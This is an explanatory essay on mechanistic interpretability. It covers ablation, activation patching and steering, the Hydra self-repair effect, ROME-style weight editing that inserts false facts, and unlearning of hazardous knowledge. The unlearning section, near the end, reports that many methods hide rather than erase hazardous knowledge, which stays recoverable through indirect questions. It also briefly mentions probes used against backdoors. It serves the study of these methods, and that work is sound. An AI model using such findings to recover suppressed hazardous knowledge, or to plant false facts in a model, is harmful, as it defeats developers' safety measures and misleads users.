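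Even a well-chosen unit may not stand for one thing, although both camps tend to assume it does. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used optimisation to find a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer well for their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt searched for such vectors deliberately, so they may be rare among directions that come from averages or dictionaries. Still, a label that fits a direction at one strength can be wrong at another.

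## Testing whether a part causes the behaviour

Researchers test whether a part causes a behaviour by changing the part and observing the output. They can change it in several ways, and a part can pass one test but fail another. Ablation removes the part's contribution, which tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Activation patching copies the part's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, which tests whether the part carries the difference between the two inputs. Steering increases or decreases the part's activation, which tests whether that change is enough to produce the behaviour.

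Much of the evidence on how well the tests work comes from one small task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and others traced this answer to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of them detect that "John" occurs twice. S-Inhibition heads use that information to turn later heads' attention away from "John", and Name Mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers usually score the task by the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports an average difference of about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.

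### Removing, copying and pushing

To ablate a part, a researcher runs the model once normally and once with the part's output replaced, and compares the score $y$:

$$\text{effect of ablation} = y_{\text{ablated}} - y_{\text{normal}}$$

Researchers can replace a part's output with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its output on another text chosen at random, which is called resample ablation. These replacements can give different results, partly because transformers rescale the residual stream before reading from it. Suppose the correct token's score is 12, of which one head contributes 1, and removing that head shrinks the stream by a tenth. The rescaling then multiplies the remaining 11 by 10/9, which raises the score to 12.2 even though the head's own contribution was positive.

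Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this in Pythia-160M, a small open model. They ablated one head and looked at the tokens where it had contributed most. The residual stream shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with a random replacement, on 99% when they used the average, and on all of them when they used zero. They suggest avoiding replacement with zero, or holding the rescaling fixed during the ablation.

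Activation patching needs two prompts. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activation of one part, and then runs "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the part's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part matters for recalling where the landmark is. (Causal tracing, which researchers use to look for the place where a model stores a fact, is a version of this test.) Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the usual effect measure, the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

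$$\text{recovery} = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The clean run, here the one about the Eiffel Tower, supplies the activation, and the corrupted run receives it. If "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 in the clean run, trails it by 4 in the corrupted run and ties with it after the patch, the recovery is (0 + 4)/(4 + 4), or one half.

Which parts the test can find depends on the second prompt. Here, the answer to both prompts is a place, so a part that represents "the answer is a place" has nearly the same activation in both runs. Patching it changes nothing, even if the model could not answer without it.

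For steering, the effect is how often the behaviour occurs with the push minus how often it occurs without. By this measure, Turner and colleagues' wedding vector had a very large effect. A large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output, so researchers have to compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length. The probe direction that Harabor and colleagues tried against backdoors failed this comparison. Success shows that a push of that strength is sufficient to cause the behaviour, but the model may still produce the behaviour by some other route without the push.

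| Test | Question | Effect measure | What the answer also depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Does the behaviour need the part? | Score with the part replaced, minus normal score | The replacement value, and whether other parts compensate |
| Activation patching | Does the part carry the difference between two inputs? | Share of the gap between two runs that the patch closes | The choice of prompts, and which run receives the patch |
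| Steering | Is pushing the part enough? | Rate of the behaviour with the push, minus the rate without it | The strength, and what a random push would do |

### Backup parts

Suppose a model's output is the larger of two numbers, A and B, and both equal 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. Someone who ablates one part at a time will therefore find that neither has an effect and wrongly rule out both.

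Patching can find them if it copies clean values into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Suppose A and B are both 0 on a second input, so the output is 0 too. Copying A's value of 1 into that run raises the output to 1, and so does copying B's. Noising does the opposite, putting a corrupted value into a clean run, and here it misses both parts, as ablation does.

If the output were the *smaller* of A and B, the results would reverse. Noising either part would lower the output from 1 to 0, while denoising either one alone would leave it at 0.

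Real models turned out to have something like backup parts. When Wang and others removed the Name Movers from GPT-2 small, other heads took over some of the name-copying. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of each layer in turn with outputs from other prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the top answer's logit, with the total effect of ablating the layer.

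In most layers, ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct effect alone would, even though later layers also lost an input they may rely on. Ablating one attention layer often made a later one contribute more, hence the name "Hydra effect". Late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and others had suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts off, caused this compensation, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it.

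Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head.

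Some of the measured repair is hardly repair at all. Rescaling of the residual stream accounted for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though this figure is only a rough guide. In other cases, a later neuron normally cancels part of what the head writes. If the head adds 1 and the neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by only 0.3 even though nothing has taken over the head's function. Whether or not true repair occurs, a part's direct effect can greatly overstate how far removing it will suppress a behaviour.

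### Interactions between components

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out exactly how noising and denoising differ. They treat the model as one part plus everything that bypasses it. Write $Y(1,1)$ for the output when both are clean, $Y(1,0)$ when only the part is clean, and so on. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{denoising}} + \text{interaction}$$

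$$\text{interaction} = Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)-Y(0,1)+Y(0,0)$$

In the larger-of-two example, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the noising effect (0) is one less than the denoising effect (1). In the smaller-of-two example, the interaction is +1.

The strongest Name Mover in GPT-2 small behaves much like A in the first example. Restoring it in a corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.58, while corrupting it in a clean run (noising) lowers the difference by 0.29. It ranks first of all 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising, the more common method. Four backup heads that resemble Name Movers rank between 4 and 12 by denoising and between 15 and 128 by noising.

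Denoising can also miss heads that contribute to the behaviour. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name have almost no effect when restored alone, because the heads that would use their output are still running on the corrupted prompt. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them there. A researcher who wants a full list of candidates therefore needs to run both tests.

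How much the two rankings disagree depends heavily on the corrupted prompt. When it swaps the two names, the rank correlation between noising and denoising scores is 0.92 (1 would be perfect agreement). When it contains no repeated name, the correlation falls to 0.51, and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Swapping the names gives higher agreement but obscures part of the circuit, because the corrupted prompt still contains a repeated name. Several heads that help detect the repetition drop out of the top 26, including one that ranks second with the other prompts.

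Groups of parts also interact. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the whole 26-head circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since removing them then lowers the logit difference by 1.44. With the circuit gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, which single-head scores would not have predicted.

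Scoring pairs of heads would be better, but even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs. Some faster search methods, including several baselines in *AtP* (2024), assume that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects, which fails when there are backup parts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) instead scores whole sets of heads, by removal and by recovery in both patching directions.

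*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) used an artificial network with known redundant parts to measure how much testing parts in pairs helps. Raising the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 cut the error in predicting untried interventions from 0.0335 to 0.0148, but the method still did not reliably find parts that work only in combination.

Researchers often measure a head's effect once and then reuse the number to describe a whole circuit. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, asked when that is safe. Suppose the output is a cubic polynomial in two parts' activations, and the first part affects the second linearly. The polynomial has 10 coefficients, but patching one part at a time determines only 7 combinations of them. With five parts, there are 56 coefficients and patching determines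 16 combinations.

The direct test is to set both parts at once and compute the same four-way difference as in the interaction formula. Kadu and colleagues did this for S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.6% of its typical size, though single settings could be off by much more (17% at worst in a typical run). So the measured effect mostly carries over, but only in a narrow sense, because the experiment fixed the Name Mover's output and S-Inhibition heads act largely by changing that output. For the same reason, the result is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found.

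### Waking an unused pathway

Researchers can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

This can succeed on the wrong part of a network, even though it seems precise because it changes the activation much less than replacing a whole layer does. Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network in which this happens. For an input $x$, its three hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output always equals $x$. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second has a connection but is always 0, so only the third contributes to the output.

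Suppose we now patch from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, even though it doesn't change the third unit, which normally determines the output. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to change the second unit, which can affect the output but normally never does.

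They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used an optimiser to search one feed-forward block for a direction that would make the model treat the two names as if they were swapped. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the entire block, which contains the direction, increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. When they did the same to a direction in the residual stream, the reduction fell only from 141% to 128%. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. The first direction, unlike the second, seems to depend on a pathway that the model does not normally use.

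Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Their best argument is that the check can reject a sound explanation. In the same tiny network, the third unit is plainly the right answer, yet it fails the check. Once they remove the part of its direction that has no effect through the output weights, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

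They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and a 50% fall in the logit difference can move a probability by as little as 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the logit difference, arguing that several parts often contribute to the same behaviour and that three contributions of that size would change the answer. In a second experiment, on facts, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, which makes it easy to find a direction that works only for that pair.

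*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits the dispute by comparing each direction with the whole site that contains it. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues had accepted has a larger effect than patching the entire stream at that point, which had an effect of 124%. Having a larger effect than the whole site is therefore a reason to suspect a direction, but not enough to reject it.

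Both sides of this exchange accept that the patches change the output. Someone who only wants control may not care whether the pathway was in use before the patch. But a patch that activates a previously unused pathway puts the model into states that ordinary text does not produce, so the model's behaviour on ordinary text is a poor guide to what else the patch will do.

### From relevance to role

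All three tests can show that a part is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour. They do not by themselves show its causal role, which is the operation it performs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, illustrate the difference with songbirds. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch makes its song fall apart at once, but if the same region is permanently destroyed, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream, so the first result does not show what the region itself contributes.

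Ablating part of a language model is closer to the momentary silencing, because the model has no chance to relearn. Its remaining weights are still adjusted to the part that was removed. A drop in performance could mean that the part did the task, or that later parts don't work properly without it.

A set of interventions, such as removing A, then B, then both, can distinguish such possibilities when a single intervention cannot. In another of Hu and colleagues' examples, neuroscientists silenced a motor-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, and activity there soon returned to its normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. The comparison suggests that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

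Hu and colleagues advise finding a part's role by first stating the operation, then working out where its effects should appear and which later quantities should or should not change. The test of the look-alike "green" features followed this pattern.

### A short procedure

1. State a prediction that a rival account would not make. Rivals do exist: Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two research groups that gave seemingly valid but incompatible explanations of the same model on the same algorithmic task. Suppose one account holds that a head copies the remaining name and another that it only suppresses a repeated one. On a prompt in which no name repeats, the first predicts that removing the head will matter and the second that it won't. The original prompts cannot separate them.

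2. Fix the prompts, the replacement value and the threshold for success, then test on fresh prompts. Kadu and colleagues first found their small interaction in data they had already explored. They then registered their size limits and collected 24 new prompts from 8 sentence templates, and all 8 templates met the limits.

3. Run the same intervention on random directions or unrelated heads, over the same range of strengths. When Kadu and colleagues compared two patching designs with unequal ranges, 105 of 185 runs seemed to show an advantage for one of them, and with matched ranges only 9 did. If the controls are too small to measure, the comparison is unresolved. This happened with their control heads, many of whose effects were close to the rounding error of the computation.

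4. Report the uncertainty, and say which inputs and interventions the result covers. For any score between 0 and 1, such as recovery, Asiaee gives a simple bound on the number of tests $n$ needed for a margin of error $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 738 tests. The bound assumes that the researcher chose $n$ in advance. Someone who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin. The simplest method that allows for this gives a margin of about 0.11 after 738 tests. Asiaee's more efficient method needs 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simplest one. Some apparent differences between methods on GPT-2 small turned out to have no statistical support.

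## Editing weights: changing and removing facts

Editing facts is a good test of whether knowing a model's parts helps researchers change it, because the results are easy to check. If a researcher edits a model so that the Space Needle is in Paris, they can check whether the model gives that answer, whether it still does so when the question is reworded, and whether it still places other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. One approach is to find where the model stores the fact and change the weights there. Researchers can rewrite single facts this way with fairly few side effects, but the method they used to find where a fact is stored was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

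### Tracing a fact through the model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave GPT-2-XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and looked for the activations that matter most to the answer. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with a particular kind of corrupted run. The prompt stays the same, but the researchers add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name before the first layer, so the model loses track of the subject and will probably answer wrongly. They then put back one clean activation, at one layer and one token position, and score it by how far it brings back the right answer:

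$$\text{indirect effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. This effect was the new finding. The last layers also had large effects at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model is about to answer there. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring the feed-forward blocks' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

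Meng and colleagues then restored clean activations while keeping the feed-forward blocks at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but nothing similar happened when the researchers kept attention in its corrupted state instead. They concluded that the middle feed-forward blocks take in the subject's name and add what the model knows about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact equally well.

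### Writing a new fact

Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to test this account. ROME changes one weight matrix $W$ in one feed-forward block. The columns of $W$ are the output vectors of the block's neurons, so if $k$ is the vector of the neurons' activations, the block adds $Wk$ to the residual stream. ROME treats $k$ as a key and $Wk$ as the value that the key retrieves. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris requires a key for "Space Needle" and a value that makes the model answer "Paris".

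The key $k_*$ is the average of the neurons' activations at the last token of "Space Needle", with 50 short random texts placed before the name. For the value $v_*$, an optimiser searches for a vector that makes "Paris" likely when it replaces the block's output at that token. The optimiser also has to keep the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the landmark remains a tower. The edit then adds a single matrix to $W$:

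$$\hat{W} = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,u^{\top} \qquad u = \frac{C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The bracket is a column vector, the difference between the value we want and the one the key retrieves now, and $u^{\top}$ is a row vector. The division makes $u^{\top}k_*$ equal to 1, so the new matrix maps $k_*$ to $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*)$, which is $v_*$. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name. This pattern is regular enough that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to identify a model's edited layer.

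The side effects follow from the same formula. For any other key $k$,

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + (u^{\top}k)\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

Every subject therefore gets the same push towards Paris, multiplied by $u^{\top}k$. If all keys have length 1 and we ignore $C$, then $u$ is $k_*$, and $u^{\top}k$ is the cosine of the angle between $k$ and $k_*$. A subject whose key has a cosine of 0.5 with the Space Needle's key receives half the change, and only subjects whose keys are at right angles to the Space Needle's receive none.

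The matrix $C$ is meant to limit this damage. It records how strongly the neurons are active, individually and together, on a sample of Wikipedia text. Suppose there are two neurons, with average squared activations of 4 and 1 and no tendency to be active together, and let $k_*$ be (1, 1). Without $C$, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each receive half the change. With it, $u$ becomes (0.2, 0.8), so the first key receives a fifth of the change and the second four fifths. Shifting the change away from directions that are strongly active in ordinary text reduces the average damage, but it increases the damage to a rare subject that depends on the second neuron.

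Meng and colleagues measured edits with CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, along with rewordings and similar subjects for which the old answer remains true. The following percentages are some of their results for GPT-2-XL on 7,500 of these statements.

| Method | New answer beats old one | Same, on rewordings | Similar subjects keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
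| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning (ordinary further training) inserted the new fact but also corrupted what the model said about many similar subjects. Capping the weight changes protected those subjects, but the new fact then failed to carry over to other wordings. ROME did well at both protecting similar subjects and carrying the fact over to new wordings. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model said that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit, whereas two rival methods made it describe Millikan as a medical scientist.

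The edited model also invents further facts to fit the new one, such as Curie's vaccine, which is a reason for caution. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models. They judged ROME's texts consistent with the inserted fact more often than those from capped fine-tuning, but found ROME's texts less fluent, a loss that did not show up in the automatic measures.

### Choosing a layer

Averaged over many facts, ROME's edits generalised best in the middle layers, where causal tracing also found its large early effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they knew both where and how the model stores facts. But the averages can match even if tracing is wrong about every individual fact. Suppose tracing places one fact in layer 3 and another in layer 15, while both are easiest to edit in layer 9. The average traced layer and the average best layer for editing are then both 9.

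*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison fact by fact. The study used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact prompts that the model already completed correctly. For each fact and layer, the researchers computed a tracing effect, the share of the lost probability that restoring clean activations recovered. They restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and kept the largest effect across tokens.

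They then used ROME to edit each fact at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28 in turn, and scored how far the edit raised the probability $p$ of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

The tracing effect at a layer barely predicts the rewrite score from editing that layer, so tracing is a poor guide to where a fact is easiest to change. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

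The 94.7% figure makes the choice of layer seem to matter more than it does. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the layer probably explains so much of the variation in scores mainly because edits to the last layer often fail. Because nearly all the scores are high, tracing also has little variation to explain. The high scores themselves matter more to anyone editing a model. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing at layer 6 achieved 99% of the maximum possible rewrite score. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion using scores for rewordings and similar subjects, GPT-2-XL, a second dataset, and a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

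Inserting a falsehood may be the wrong task to compare with tracing, which is used to find what restores a true answer. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other tasks that resemble tracing more closely. Their goals for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" were as follows.

| Task | What the edit should do |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
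| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer that noise had produced |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely than it already is |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject |

They tried each task with ROME, its successor MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The choice of layer alone now explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, but fact forcing copies the set-up of tracing and has hardly any practical use. Tracing added almost nothing for erasure, where we would most expect the storage location to matter.

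Hase and colleagues suggest that a model can be edited at a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact because information about a subject builds up over many layers, and a strong enough edit at one can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They found this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

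### What a successful edit is evidence for

Researchers often reason in the other direction too, concluding that a behaviour is located in a component because editing that component changed the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch started from an existing method that trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B to tell truthful answers from false ones. The probes are trained on examples from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. The method then adds a truthfulness direction to the outputs of the 16 heads whose probes are most accurate. Wang and Veitch compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads worked far better, and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. Many researchers would consider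 this enough evidence to report that truthfulness is located in those 16 heads.

But the direction and the choice of heads came from the same activations. Where a probe is inaccurate, the direction is probably poor as well, so a head could fail this test because of a bad push. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Like ROME's, each edit was a rank-one change to a weight matrix, here the one that carries the heads' outputs $o$ into the residual stream $r$:

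$$r' = r + (a^{\top}o)\,Wb$$

Training determines $a$ and $b$, and $b$ is zero for every head outside the set. The edit adds a fixed vector $Wb$ to the stream, scaled by $a^{\top}o$, which depends on the input.

Training the edit at the 16 selected heads made the model about as truthful and informative as training it at all the heads at once. Training it at 16 random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them matched the full training, though none of the five had an accurate probe. The other 19 fell short, so the choice of head matters, but the model clearly doesn't store its truthfulness in a single place. The selected heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. They may matter a little for the probability the model assigns to given answers, even if they aren't especially useful for controlling what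 it writes.

This result covers one behaviour in one fairly old model, but the argument behind it is more general. Later layers respond to whatever is in the residual stream, so a well-trained edit may work in many places. Wang and Veitch point out that a successful edit proves localisation in the weakest sense, that an edit there can change the behaviour. Monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads requires a much stronger sense, in which the behaviour cannot change without those heads. Successful editing alone doesn't even show that the heads are better places to edit than random ones.

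### What "stored" might mean

Defenders of localisation can point out, as Hase and colleagues do, that tracing helped with other decisions. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues can also argue that their conjecture predicted part of the result, since it implied that the choice among middle layers would hardly matter, though it doesn't explain the successful edits at layers 1 and 25.

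A second reply is that "stored" has at least three meanings. Information is stored in a place if a probe can read it from the activations there, if the model's answer depends on those activations, or if changing the weights there changes the answer. Causal tracing tests the second and editing tests the third. On this view, a successful edit doesn't show that the model normally retrieves the fact from the edited place, so tracing may still be right about how the fact normally reaches the output. Hase and colleagues accept that it may be, and object only to using tracing to choose where to edit or using edits to confirm tracing.

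A fact may also have no single location in any of these senses. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If so, an explanation can be correct and readable without containing one obvious thing to edit.

Others reply that layers are too coarse, since causal tracing often restores five or ten together, which could blur quite different mechanisms. Pan and others selected individual feed-forward neurons to edit and obtained more specific edits than by changing whole layers. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) uses causal localisation to choose which weights to change when removing a capability, and reserves a fifth of its questions for that step so that the final test uses different ones. Finer maps may well do better than the one Hase and colleagues tested. Convincing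 evidence would require a comparison with equally well-trained edits at randomly chosen targets of the same size, a test that the truthfulness heads failed.

Perhaps the best defence of ROME is that the explanation suggested how to make the edit. If the block is a memory that looks things up by subject, the edit should write a value that depends on the subject's key. This seems to be why ROME did far less harm to similar subjects than the fine-tuning in the table, which also changed a single layer. But this is weaker evidence about the model than it looks, because the formula can be applied to any weight matrix, and a matrix can accept a new key and value without having served as a memory for facts before. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the formula to several matrices in a language model that is not a transformer.

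### Related facts and repeated edits

If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and visitors would pay in euros. Later benchmarks such as RippleEdits and MQuAKE test such consequences, and edited models that give the new fact correctly often fail these tests. This is unsurprising given ROME's formula, because the edit responds to a key computed at the last token of the subject's name, and a question that describes the tower without naming it may produce a very different key. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Editing the Space Needle's location doesn't change the model's answer to a question about Seattle's iconic landmark, and changing that answer requires a second edit.

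Edits also change facts that should have stayed the same, and these unintended changes are harder to find. CounterFact checks similar subjects, such as other things in the same city. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) finds that when entities share internal representations, removing knowledge about one can damage knowledge about another that appears unrelated. This fits the cosine formula, because two keys can be close together even when the names seem unrelated. Testing only obvious neighbours will therefore miss some of the damage.

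*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) examined ROME, MEMIT and two other successors, PMET and AlphaEdit, in a two-layer model trained on artificial facts. An edit can distort how the model represents many entities besides the one it targets, which the paper calls representation shattering. The other three methods share ROME's assumptions about where a model stores facts, and in this model causal tracing did point to the first feed-forward layer.

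Further edits add to the damage. Suppose one edit gives the Space Needle exactly the right value, and each later edit makes a change of size 1 to another subject whose key has a cosine of 0.1 with the Space Needle's. In the simple case without $C$, each later edit moves the Space Needle's value by 0.1. If these movements point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and 100 edits move the value by about 0.1 × √100 = 1, as much as a complete edit. If they all point the same way, 10 edits move it that far.

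Real models show something similar. In 2024, Akshat Gupta and others used ROME and MEMIT to edit models many times in a row. The models gradually lost earlier edits and general ability, then deteriorated abruptly. In 2025, Wanli Yang and others tested edited models on realistic question answering. Earlier tests had given models parts of the correct answer and suggested that single edits succeeded about 96% of the time. Without that help, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the methods failed badly after 1,000 successive edits.

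Newer methods are designed to handle more edits. MEMIT calculates the changes for up to thousands of facts together and spreads them over several layers. AlphaEdit first finds directions in which the keys of protected facts have almost no component, then restricts the edit to those directions. Protected facts then change very little, but the weights may have to change more to store the new fact. If the new fact's key has a cosine of 0.5 with a protected key, 87% of its length lies outside the protected direction, and the weight change must be 1.15 times as large to have the same effect. At a cosine of 0.9, only 44% of its length lies outside, and the change must be 2.3 times as large. Each additional protected fact can reduce the usable length further, and the larger weight change may affect facts left out of the protected set.

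### Removing hazardous knowledge

Some developers want to remove a model's knowledge of a subject after training, rather than change its answers. This is called unlearning. Much of the safety work on it uses *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The published questions were screened to remove sensitive material, and the paper also introduced an unlearning method called RMU. Unlearning is usually considered successful if the model scores much lower on these questions with little change in general ability.

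A model may score low because it has lost the knowledge, or because it fails to answer despite still having it. Suppose an activation $h$ is 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, and the model's last step multiplies $h$ by a weight of 3. Changing the weight to 0 makes the output the same in both cases, so no question can reveal the answer, but $h$ still distinguishes true statements from false ones. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes the general argument that training can make the final step insensitive to a subject while earlier layers still represent it.

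Shone and Dunlap studied publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They compared neurons before and after unlearning and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Where unlearning carried over to new questions, it seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, by teaching the model to react to the subject rather than by removing the facts.

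Other recent results are similar. The method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cut a small Qwen model's compliance with hazardous requests by 91.4%, but the model's score on the cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. The paper acknowledges that the method mainly taught the model to refuse. In another model, the score on hazardous questions fell substantially, but general knowledge fell too.

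*ShadowBench* (2026) tested models that were supposed to have forgotten particular people, including Elon Musk. One model could hardly recall the facts directly but still answered 58% to 69% of indirect questions correctly. Another had forgotten more, but through general damage that also reduced its accuracy on neighbouring facts to 48.4%. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) likewise reports that a model can seem to have forgotten something on standard tests when the information can still be recovered.

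The LessWrong post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues that most unlearning methods change the weights very little, so the structure that supported the capability is still there. We would expect this if the model spreads its knowledge over many parts and training finds the easiest way to lower one score.

Not everyone would call the result hiding. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed only if someone can bring it out without changing the weights. By that standard, RMU and another common method, NPO, do erase knowledge, and the paper's measurement of the model's activations falls to the level for things the model never knew. The paper does not claim that the erasure is permanent. Forgetting that meets this weaker standard may be enough for a developer that keeps the weights private, but one that publishes them has to consider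 what others could do to them.

Newer methods leave less of the removed knowledge in the model. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tested its method, PINT, against others by training probes on every layer of the models after unlearning. At the layer where probes recovered the most forgotten tokens, they recovered fewer with PINT than with any other method compared. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) focuses on reducing side effects and reports 30 times less disruption of general performance, with prediction error on Wikipedia text rising by only 0.1%.

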